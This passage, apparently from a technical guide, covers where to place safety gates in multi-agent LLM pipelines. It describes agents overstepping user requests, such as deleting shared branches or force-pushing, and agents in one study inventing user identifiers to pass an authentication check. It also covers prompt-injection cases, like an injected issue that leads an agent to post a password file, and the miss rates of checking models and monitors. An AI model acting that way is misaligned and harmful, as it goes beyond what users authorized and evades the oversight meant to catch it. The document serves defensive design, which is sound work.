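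The third agent followed its own rules. The fault was at the handoff, where untrusted data became part of an instruction and lost its label. In much the same way, adk-bot's comment gave a stranger's request the standing of a collaborator's. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a typed interface with separate fields for the instruction and the data. The sender's interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it crosses the interface.

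In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average with no defense, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none when the labels crossed the handoffs. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs had crossed a handoff in this way. The last improvement is small, but the attacks weren't designed to exploit handoffs, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could presumably succeed far more often.

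The software that propagates labels can itself mislabel values. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could treat an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer text. The interpreter could also leave a value marked public even though the value revealed a secret, because the instruction that would have changed the label was in a branch that didn't run. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits problems of the second kind.

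Products have begun to support labels. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding agent and in the server that connects agents to GitHub.

One of its examples involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to read it yet, has asked about the numbers. Once the agent has read both messages, it needs approval to send anything it writes to anyone but Alex, including a reply to Marco, because only Alex could read both.

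The labels in these products are coarse. GitHub's server marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository, any instruction injected into the report is then labeled trusted. Whoever imports outside material would have to preserve its label, because the agent that reads the material later cannot restore the label.

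Rules about who may read data also fail to block some actions that an injection can cause. In Microsoft's main example, instructions injected into an issue lead an agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment, and the policy blocks the comment because the file is private. A rule that checks only for private content would still let the same injection post harmless-looking public text, which was enough to start the second agent in Google's repository. Preventing that also requires a rule about who influenced the comment.

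Developers have to label each data source. If they don't label a tool, the Agent Framework treats its data as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes the check without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would make a forgotten label as noticeable as a forgotten allowlist entry.

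## Claude Code's auto mode: a second model checks each action

Allowlists and data-origin rules rely on conditions written in advance, but it is hard to write such conditions for what a user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives the example of a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's history). The agent found branches on a shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The command was valid and the agent had the access it needed, but the user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer.

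Claude Code used to require the user to approve most commands. In auto mode, a checking model decides instead. Anthropic tuned this model mainly to catch agents that do more than the user would approve or that misjudge what an action will affect. It can block an action whatever the cause, including prompt injection. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August, so for many users this model is now the main check on what the agent does to their servers and accounts.

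### From a proposed action to a decision

Many actions never reach the checking model. Anthropic's current documentation gives a fixed order, in which the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. Ordinary code applies the rules that the user or the user's organization has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask a person, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run.
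2. The same code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the project's folder, with exceptions for some protected files.
3. Everything else goes to the checking model, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the folder.

In the March design, the checking model first acts as a fast filter that outputs a single token, block or allow, under instructions to lean toward blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs; otherwise, the model processes the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower step runs only occasionally.

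The second model's instructions also rank the rules. A few, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, always block an action. Most others allow an action if the user asked for exactly that. Anthropic explains that asking Claude to "force-push this branch" (overwrite its history on the server) is specific enough, but asking it to "clean up the repo" is not.

After a block, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. But if an agent tried three harmful routes to the same goal, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. Verdicts on similar commands probably aren't independent, so the real figure should be lower, but Claude Code still limits retries by going back to asking a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When an automated run has nobody to ask, Claude now continues without the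 blocked action, whereas the March version ended the run, so the limit no longer stops the agent from trying again.

If the checking model returns no verdict, Claude Code doesn't run the action. When Anthropic's server does the checking, Claude Code can also refuse an action that other software changed after the check. This addresses the gap between checking and acting that Meyer described for parallel programs.

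### What the checking model reads

The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code first removes all of the agent's explanations and all tool results.

Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the checking model to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It removes the tool results because hostile text enters through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation," and the agent tries to do so. The checking model never reads the file, but it doesn't need to, because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

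When Anthropic tested other combinations, adding the explanations and tool results made the model worse at judging real cases of overreach. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The main disadvantage is the loss of provenance. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the checking model can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. CaMeL has the opposite strengths, since it records where the ID came from but can't judge whether the user wanted that job canceled. Claude Code now lets developers restore some of this information with a script that attaches a note to a tool's result. The checking model reads the note as context from the application. The note's safety depends on the script, which shouldn't copy text from the result into the note.

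The checking model also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent follows. Anthropic doesn't let a project's settings files change auto mode's rules, because a downloaded project could then come with its own exceptions. But a project can include a CLAUDE.md file, so whoever writes it can influence both models.

The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate probe scans them for injected instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe or the agent's caution, and then lead to an action that seems to fit the user's request.

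Simon Willison suggests an attack that might do this. A third-party package includes instructions for the agent to fetch model files with a certain command before running the tests, and the command installs a malicious program that sends out all the data it can find. The user asked for the tests, and fetching files first is a normal step. Willison isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

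### Checks when agents delegate work

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, which works in its own session. In that session, the main agent's instruction appears in place of the user's message. A checking model that read only the subagent's session would therefore treat the whole task as requested by the user. The account check in Google's ADK repository failed in a similar way.

Auto mode checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the usual sequence of rules and checks. When the subagent finishes, the checking model reviews its work and final report before the main agent reads the report. This review is needed because a subagent with a harmless task may read an injected instruction halfway through.

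The return check is weaker than the others. If the checking model finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. Passing the report on is defensible, since Gong and colleagues found that deleting a correct draft by mistake is harmful. But they also found that a general warning helped less than pointing to the exact error. If the checking model is unavailable, the main agent receives the report with a note to verify the work. The check also runs after the subagent has acted, so it can only affect what happens next.

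Agents can also influence each other outside these handoffs. The checking model reviews direct messages between agents, and its default rules block comments that command automated systems, such as one telling a bot to deploy a program. The ADK attack relied on a similar comment.

### The March figures

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary tool calls, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user authorized, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

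| Type of error | Fast filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step can only release actions that the filter flagged, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. It released about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions that the filter had caught. That seems a good tradeoff for an agent that runs hundreds of commands a day. A pipeline that takes few actions, each hard to reverse, might do better with the filter alone.

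The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to force-push. In others, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

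To consent to a dangerous action, the user currently has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. One approval normally covers one action. A user can also set limits, for example by telling Claude not to push any changes. The checking model rereads these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action, so they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

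The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), also concerns consent. It used 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear scope or risk, and judged the 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Of the 253, 93 were edits to files in the project's folder, which the checking model never reviews. On the other 160, auto mode still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

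Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made their requests ambiguous. The 81.0% is a poor estimate for everyday use, but the gap for file edits results from the design. In the cleanup tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9%, agents without the expected command-line program often edited the underlying files directly, with the same effect. The ADK filter had a similar gap because it checked commands but not file-writing tools. Anthropic exempts edits in the project's folder because a developer can review them afterwards through version control. Later review works for source code, but not for a file that another program acts on immediately.

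### People who click "approve"

Auto mode replaces a person's review, so its miss rate is hard to interpret without a comparable rate for people. Anthropic published one in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

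The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also points out that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. That is weaker evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The planted commands are a much better test, though the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The study gives no false-positive rate for either side. Willison accepts its main finding about constant approval prompts but notes that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through.

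A comparison of real sessions gave a similar result. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work people did in each mode.

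Anthropic's study can also be used to work out what a person would add behind the checking model. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and allowed six that testers refused. The number of commands on which auto mode and the testers agreed can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
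| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' general carelessness explains only part of why the gain is so small. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused six. They were more likely to miss a command if auto mode had missed it, much as the three gates in the financial pipeline missed the same figures. Some of the planted commands may have been harder for both the testers and auto mode to recognize as dangerous.

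A person who approves prompts out of habit is therefore almost useless behind this checking model. People evidently do read plans, though. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because they sense danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The decline from 17% to 5% suggests keeping such requests rare.

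### Apollo Research's planted attacks

By mid-July, the AI safety company Apollo Research had tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the checking model, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether the user has unsaved work. Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

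The improved version caught about half of these new attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had already studied, which could make the improvement look larger than it is. But if the miss rate on the new attacks also started at 12%, the reported changes would bring it to about 7.8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to new attacks. Anthropic, which reported these results, warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

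Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no figures but raises the question of when a gate should intervene. It can intervene when an agent introduces a risky change, or only when the agent runs or publishes that change. Intervening early blocks work that might never have caused harm, while intervening late leaves only a few chances to stop the damage.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, and when it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't permit, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that the reviewer is separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle.

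| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions it reviews | Those that fixed rules don't settle | Those that need permission to leave the sandbox |
| Agent's messages | Removed | Included, except hidden reasoning |
| Tool results | Removed | Included where relevant |
| Limit on blocked actions | 3 in a row or 20 per session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

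Auto-review's reviewer can therefore find out where a job number came from, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that it can look up missing facts. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written. The page says a user can override a refusal by approving one exact action for one retry, though the reviewer checks the retry and may still refuse.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three. OpenAI advises users with too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first. The weakness of this setup is that the reviewer never checks for harm done within the sandbox.

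In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to block. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real actions. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer, and that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

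The only direct comparison comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This is very weak evidence of which checking model is better. With no checks, only 0.09% of the attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average, or about two in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Without checks, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. It is fair to conclude only that the Claude agents resisted these particular attacks better. Trajectory Labs also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published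 the results.

The earlier result of zero did not hold against a deliberate attacker. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later in August the researcher Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Auto mode's agent and its checking model both come from Anthropic. Research from the last two years suggests that using another company's checking model, which should have different blind spots, would improve safety less than one would hope.

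*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture in a larger set of 349. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies. This matters for checking because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct.

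In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' written answers without a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

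Those models are old by now, but the problem seems to remain with newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and measured how strongly their errors were correlated, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They also converted each panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

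Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. These are the results on 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
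| 6 frontier models and 5 small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than the three from Google. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, a second model would be wrong on about 60% of the cases the first got wrong (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92), compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

Adding small open models to the frontier ones made the panel more independent, because the two groups shared few errors. The mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three frontier models from different companies, because the small models often make errors that the frontier models don't.

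Larger panels don't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one statement follows from another. Together, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and the best single model matched or beat the panel's majority vote. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. People often disagree on these questions too, so some of the errors are disputable.

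All four studies had models answer the same question from the same information. Auto mode's checking model judges whether the user authorized an action, which is a different question from the agent's, and it reads different material. Its errors may therefore overlap less with the agent's than these correlations suggest, although both models come from the same company. The tests of auto mode did not measure this overlap.

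### Choosing a checking model

A checking model makes most sense for questions that need judgment, such as whether the user's request covers an action. If a condition must always hold and code can express it, a deny rule or a sandbox is more reliable. In Claude Code, deny rules run before the checking model, so the model can't override them.

The published miss rates are a poor guide to how well a model will handle the remaining questions in another pipeline. Auto mode missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, 17% of Anthropic's real cases and 81% of the ambiguous ones. A team has to test candidate models on the actions its own pipeline takes, including harmless ones, because a model that blocks everything would miss no harmful actions.

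Changing what the checking model reads is probably a better first step than changing the company that makes it. Auto mode improved when Anthropic removed the agent's explanations and tool results from the checker's input, and again when ordinary code supplied facts about the repository. Switching between frontier companies did not make errors more independent in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. A small open model would probably share fewer blind spots with the agent, but if it could block actions by itself, it would wrongly block many of them. It may be more useful for choosing which actions a person should review.

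Before adding a second reviewer, whether model or human, a team should measure how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches. The second reviewer's overall catch rate can be misleading. For example, the testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5.2% of those that auto mode had allowed. The measurement takes many test cases. If the first checking model misses 7% of dangerous actions, a team needs about 1,400 dangerous actions to collect 100 misses.

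## Assigning the checks in one refund pipeline

The shop's refund pipeline needs most of these mechanisms, and someone has to decide where each one goes. Three questions settle most of the placements:

1. Which stage still has the information needed to detect the fault?
2. Which stage can stop the payment?
3. Which stage is beyond the influence of what it checks, so that a faulty or hijacked producer can't change the verdict?

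The information a check needs and the ability to act on the result are often in different stages. The first model reads the email, including anything an attacker wrote in it, but can't stop a payment. The payment service can stop a payment but receives only a few fields. The shop then has to either pass the information to a stage that can act, or add a gate where the information is and let that gate halt the run.

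Agents can have evidence of an error and still not act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 68 of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that agents acted on it in seven. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. A model annotated these runs, so a human check might change some of the counts.

### Malformed output and wrong values

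For malformed output, the consumer meets all three conditions. It has the schema, it can refuse to build the record, and its parser is ordinary code, so no wording in the output can make it accept a malformed record. The second model's stage therefore parses the record, and the payment service parses the decision. Constrained decoding in the two models leads to fewer rejected outputs, but the code that calls each model still has to confirm that the model finished generating.

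Catching wrong values takes two gates because the evidence is split between the email and the order record. Code next to the first model can look for the order number and the amount in the email, and copy the sender's address from the message. Code in front of the payment service can compare the amount and the address with the order record. The swapped digits in 83.50 would fail both checks.

A test in *FinVerify* (2026) suggests how much such comparisons can help. It used 67 answers to FinanceBench questions, 45 of them correct. A checker that compared the answers with companies' filed figures rejected six of the correct ones, while a model judging the same answers wrongly rejected 22. The checker also accepted four wrong answers and left 17 undecided, which somebody would have to settle. The two methods differ in more than their evidence, so the filed figures may not explain the whole gap.

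Relying on the second model to notice a bad amount by itself would be risky. In a study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

No record shows how badly the kettle was damaged. The shop could have a second model classify the damage from the email without access to the first model's answer, and send disagreements to a person.

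### Unauthorized refunds

The authorization check belongs in the payment service, or in code directly in front of it, with access to the order record, the refund rules and past refunds. The facts it relies on should come from the shop's own systems. For example, to decide whether a request is late, the check should use the time the mail server received the email. If it used a date written by a model, the model could influence the result.

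The same gate has to stop double refunds. One remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the payment service can recognize a repeat. In tests with the LIMBO benchmark, also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, putting a key on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The key should be based on the order number and the item rather than the wording of the model's request, because the model may word the request differently when it tries again.

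After a refusal, the case should go to a person. In a study Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. This single study needs replication, but it is a good reason not to let the second model keep trying other order numbers until one passes.

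### Prompt injection

No gate in this pipeline can reliably detect an injected record, so the third question matters most. The shop can limit which stages the email's text reaches. The first model gets no tools and returns only an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The second model receives this record and the order data, but not the email. The payment service accepts only a reference to the original payment.

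A rule about where values come from would not be enough. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 attacks that used a trusted value the user had never requested. A check on origin alone let all 50 through. The paper's own system also compares each sensitive value with a record of what the user asked for, and it stopped all 50. A check modeled on CaMeL also stopped them all, but it rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

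The same problem arises when a customer has two cards on file, since both card numbers come from a trusted source. Here the shop can solve it without interpreting anyone's intent, by making it a rule that the refund goes to the card that paid for the order.

An email with injected instructions could still get an intact kettle recorded as "damaged." That would trigger an undeserved refund of at most the purchase price, paid to the card used to buy the kettle. A customer could get the same refund by lying, so the injection no longer achieves more than ordinary fraud.

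A checking model can help with refunds that satisfy every rule but look odd. It should run after the fixed rules and be able to hold a payment, but not release one that the rules have refused. If it returns no usable verdict, the payment should wait. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) treats an unreadable verdict from the model checker as no objection. That is a realistic assumption for a monitor in an experiment, but the wrong default for a payment gate.

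| Mechanism | Where it sits | What it catches | What it misses | Case that showed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed interface | Each consumer's parser | Malformed records, unexpected objects | Valid but wrong values | LangChain's serialization flaw |
| Constrained decoding | Both models | Format errors, before the output leaves | Wrong values, unfinished output | The 180-minute calendar entry |
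| Comparison with a source | After extraction and before payment | Altered amounts and order numbers | Errors in the source, matters of judgment | The four-agent financial report |
| Allowlist and limits | Payment service | Forbidden actions, excessive or repeated refunds | Permitted but undeserved refunds | The command filter in Google's ADK repository |
| Data-origin rule | Payment service, using labels from ordinary code | An account number taken from an email | A wrong value from a trusted source | CaMeL |
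| Separate accounts and storage | The shop's permission settings | Borrowed authority, altered shared files | Misuse of a stage's own permissions | The Cline release, adk-bot's comments |
| Checking model | Before payment, after the fixed rules | Odd requests that no rule covers | Errors it shares with other reviewers | Claude Code's auto mode |

### 10,000 emails under three designs

This example uses invented numbers to show how the placement of gates can affect results. Suppose the shop runs a five-stage version of the pipeline, with four models, the payment service, and four handoffs between them. Without gates on values and permissions, 600 of 10,000 emails would lead to a wrong payment. In 300 of these, the first model misreads the email, and in the other 300, a later model breaks a rule or changes a sum.

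All three designs keep a schema check at every handoff. Such checks are nearly free (the fixed checks in *Signed but Not Safe* take microseconds), so malformed output isn't part of the count. The other gates work as follows:

- The gate at extraction has the email and catches 80% of the misreadings.
- The gate at payment has the order record and the rules. It catches 90% of the later faults but only half of the misreadings, including half of those that got past the extraction gate.
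- The two gates in between have only the previous stage's output. Together they catch 10% of the faults that the other two gates would miss.
- Each gate wrongly blocks 1% of the correct refunds that reach it.

| Design | Wrong payments | Correct refunds blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gates | 600 | 0 |
| Payment only | 180 | 94 |
| Extraction and payment | 60 | 187 |
| Every handoff | 54 | 370 |

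With a gate only at payment, 150 misreadings and 30 later faults get through. Adding the extraction gate cuts the misreadings to 30, which prevents 120 wrong payments but blocks 93 more correct refunds. The two middle gates prevent only six more wrong payments and block another 183 correct refunds. If a wrong payment costs the shop $40, the middle gates are worth having only if a false block costs less than about $1.30 to sort out.

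This result follows from the assumption that the middle gates have no evidence of their own. If the third model assessed photos of the damage, a gate that could see those photos might prevent many more wrong payments. The numbers also apply only to honest mistakes, since an attacker would look for whatever both gates miss. Singh and Pawar measured a similar diminishing return, with their second and third gates adding almost nothing to the first.

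### Two gates that miss the same faults

Suppose two gates each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If the second gate misses nine tenths of what the first missed, the share is

0.10 × 0.90 = 9%

Out of 600 faults, that is either six wrong payments or 54. If tested on its own, the second gate would catch 90% of faults in both cases, so the test would not show which number to expect.

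The errors of model judges are far from independent, and superficial differences between judges don't help much. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, and adding the second to a panel was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge.

A checker can also share mistakes with the producer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, represent this with a simple formula:

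effective recall = q × (1 − ρ)

Here q is the share of failures that the checker would otherwise catch, and ρ is the probability that the checker fails for the same reason as the producer. A checking model that would otherwise catch 90% of misread emails, but half the time misreads them for the same reason as the first model, catches only 45%. The formula is an assumption in a simplified model, not a measured result, but it is a reason to prefer a payment gate that uses the order record over a second model that reads the email again.

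### The cost of repeated checks

A low false-positive rate can still add up. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in its March test. With independent errors, the chance of at least one false block in 200 actions is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A shop that sends 200 refunds a day through one such gate would therefore block at least one correct refund on about 55% of days. With four gates, that rises to about 96%. If the false blocks cluster on one kind of email, they affect fewer days, but more correct refunds are blocked on each of those days.

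Anthropic says a coding agent can recover from a false block with a single retry. A wrongly blocked refund is harder to recover, because the same email will probably fail the same gate again, and a member of staff then has to deal with it while the customer waits. The 55% may also overstate how often coding sessions run into false blocks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block, whether correct or not.

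More generally, the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that each added verification stage brings less benefit than the one before, while delay and cost keep growing.

### Before, during and after a run

Dantas and colleagues distinguish three points when a system can verify an agent's work. Before execution, it can check the whole plan and reject it, but only if the whole plan already exists. At runtime, it can check each action just before the agent takes it. This works for plans that change along the way, but it can't cover actions the agent hasn't chosen yet. Afterwards, it can examine the complete record, which is useful for audits but too late to prevent harm.

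The refund pipeline can use all three. Its stages run in a fixed order, so the shop can confirm before launch that no path reaches the payment service without passing the gate. This is worth confirming because AgentProof, a program that checks workflow diagrams, found that 55% of 18 agent workflows violated a rule about human approval. The gates run during each refund. Afterwards, staff can compare a random sample of paid refunds with the original emails. This won't recover money already paid, but it would give the shop real miss rates to replace the invented ones above.

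*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets four conditions for checks during a run. The verdict must come from a component other than the one that produced the output. It must be binding. Each check must cover one level of the task, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. The number of rejections must have a limit, after which the system declines and names the level that failed. In the refund pipeline, a gate before payment meets these conditions if it tests one set of refund rules, blocks the payment when a rule fails, and sends the case to a person after a second refusal.

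The evidence for this design is still limited. Afoud and Wu ran a pilot on five questions with one small model. Agents without checks gave no answers in ten attempts, while the best version with checks answered in eight and declined to answer in the other two. That version also blocked repeated identical actions, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this may explain much of the difference.

Ordinary code made eight of the pilot's nine corrections. A model made the ninth by rejecting a placeholder answer, a mistake that three lines of code could then catch. Afoud and Wu suggest using a model as judge during development and writing fixed rules for the mistakes it catches repeatedly. The shop could do this with a few hundred test emails before it pays for a model to check every refund.

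A model can also assist a gate without deciding what passes. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), models propose what to check and review the evidence, but ordinary code computes every verdict.

### Producer, every handoff or only the acting stage

The first model in the refund pipeline can usefully guarantee the format of its output, but its guarantee does little to establish that a payment is permitted. It is the stage most exposed to hostile text, and it can't determine whether the refund period has ended. Some designers would make the producer guarantee its output, and their best argument is that the producer often has information that other stages lack. Only the first stage of the refund pipeline receives the email, and only LangChain's serializer could distinguish plain data from trusted objects. A guarantee from the producer also benefits every consumer at once.

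A gate at every handoff can remove an error before later stages build on it. A rejection also shows where the fault arose, so only that step has to run again. In a long pipeline with expensive steps, these benefits could justify gates that the refund calculation would not. But a chain of separate checks can pass a bad result. In one of Afoud and Wu's runs, every completed step returned an answer of the right type that appeared in the source documents, but the second step had named the wrong person and the third built on that mistake.

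Others would check only at the stage that acts. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the boundary between a model's decision and its execution "the only place enforcement is possible." *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) also checks the agent's tool calls, but treats that as mitigation and relies on the boundary check for enforcement. The boundary check is also small enough to audit.

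This is the most convincing of the three positions for authorization, but it depends on every payment passing through the gate. The command filter in the ADK repository left other routes open. *Kairos* (2026) therefore puts its monitor at the edge of the agent's isolated environment, which the effects of the agent's own scripts must also cross. The acting stage also can't recover information that earlier stages lost, such as the customer's description of the damage.

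The shop should therefore treat the payment gate as essential and add the extraction gate, because the payment gate can't replace the email. The shop can leave out the middle gates until one of them has its own evidence.

### When the parts come from different organizations

The shop probably writes only a small part of this pipeline. It may rent the models from one company, connect them using another's framework and send refunds through a third.

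| Organization | Checks it should own | What it can't judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Output matches the schema, with a clear signal if the model refused or stopped early | Whether the amount is right for order 4471 |
| Framework maker | Plain data stays plain data, origin labels survive each handoff, defaults are safe | Which refunds the shop allows |
| Shop | Refund rules, comparisons with the email and order record, permissions, tests of the whole pipeline | Faults hidden in its suppliers' code |
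| Payment company | Valid requests and credentials, repeated keys, limits set by the shop | Whether the kettle was cracked |

In this division, the supplier maintains the mechanism and the shop decides the policy. Auto mode is similar in that Anthropic writes the fixed instructions on how to interpret an action and recognize consent, while customers can specify which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' actions, has the application install rules that tool responses can't rewrite. Its monitor confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly. The shop would remain responsible for that judgment.

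Some checks need an owner at both the shop and the payment company. According to OWASP, bad model output is more damaging when third-party extensions don't adequately validate their inputs. The payment company should therefore validate each request even if the shop has already done so, and the shop should test whether the payment company does.

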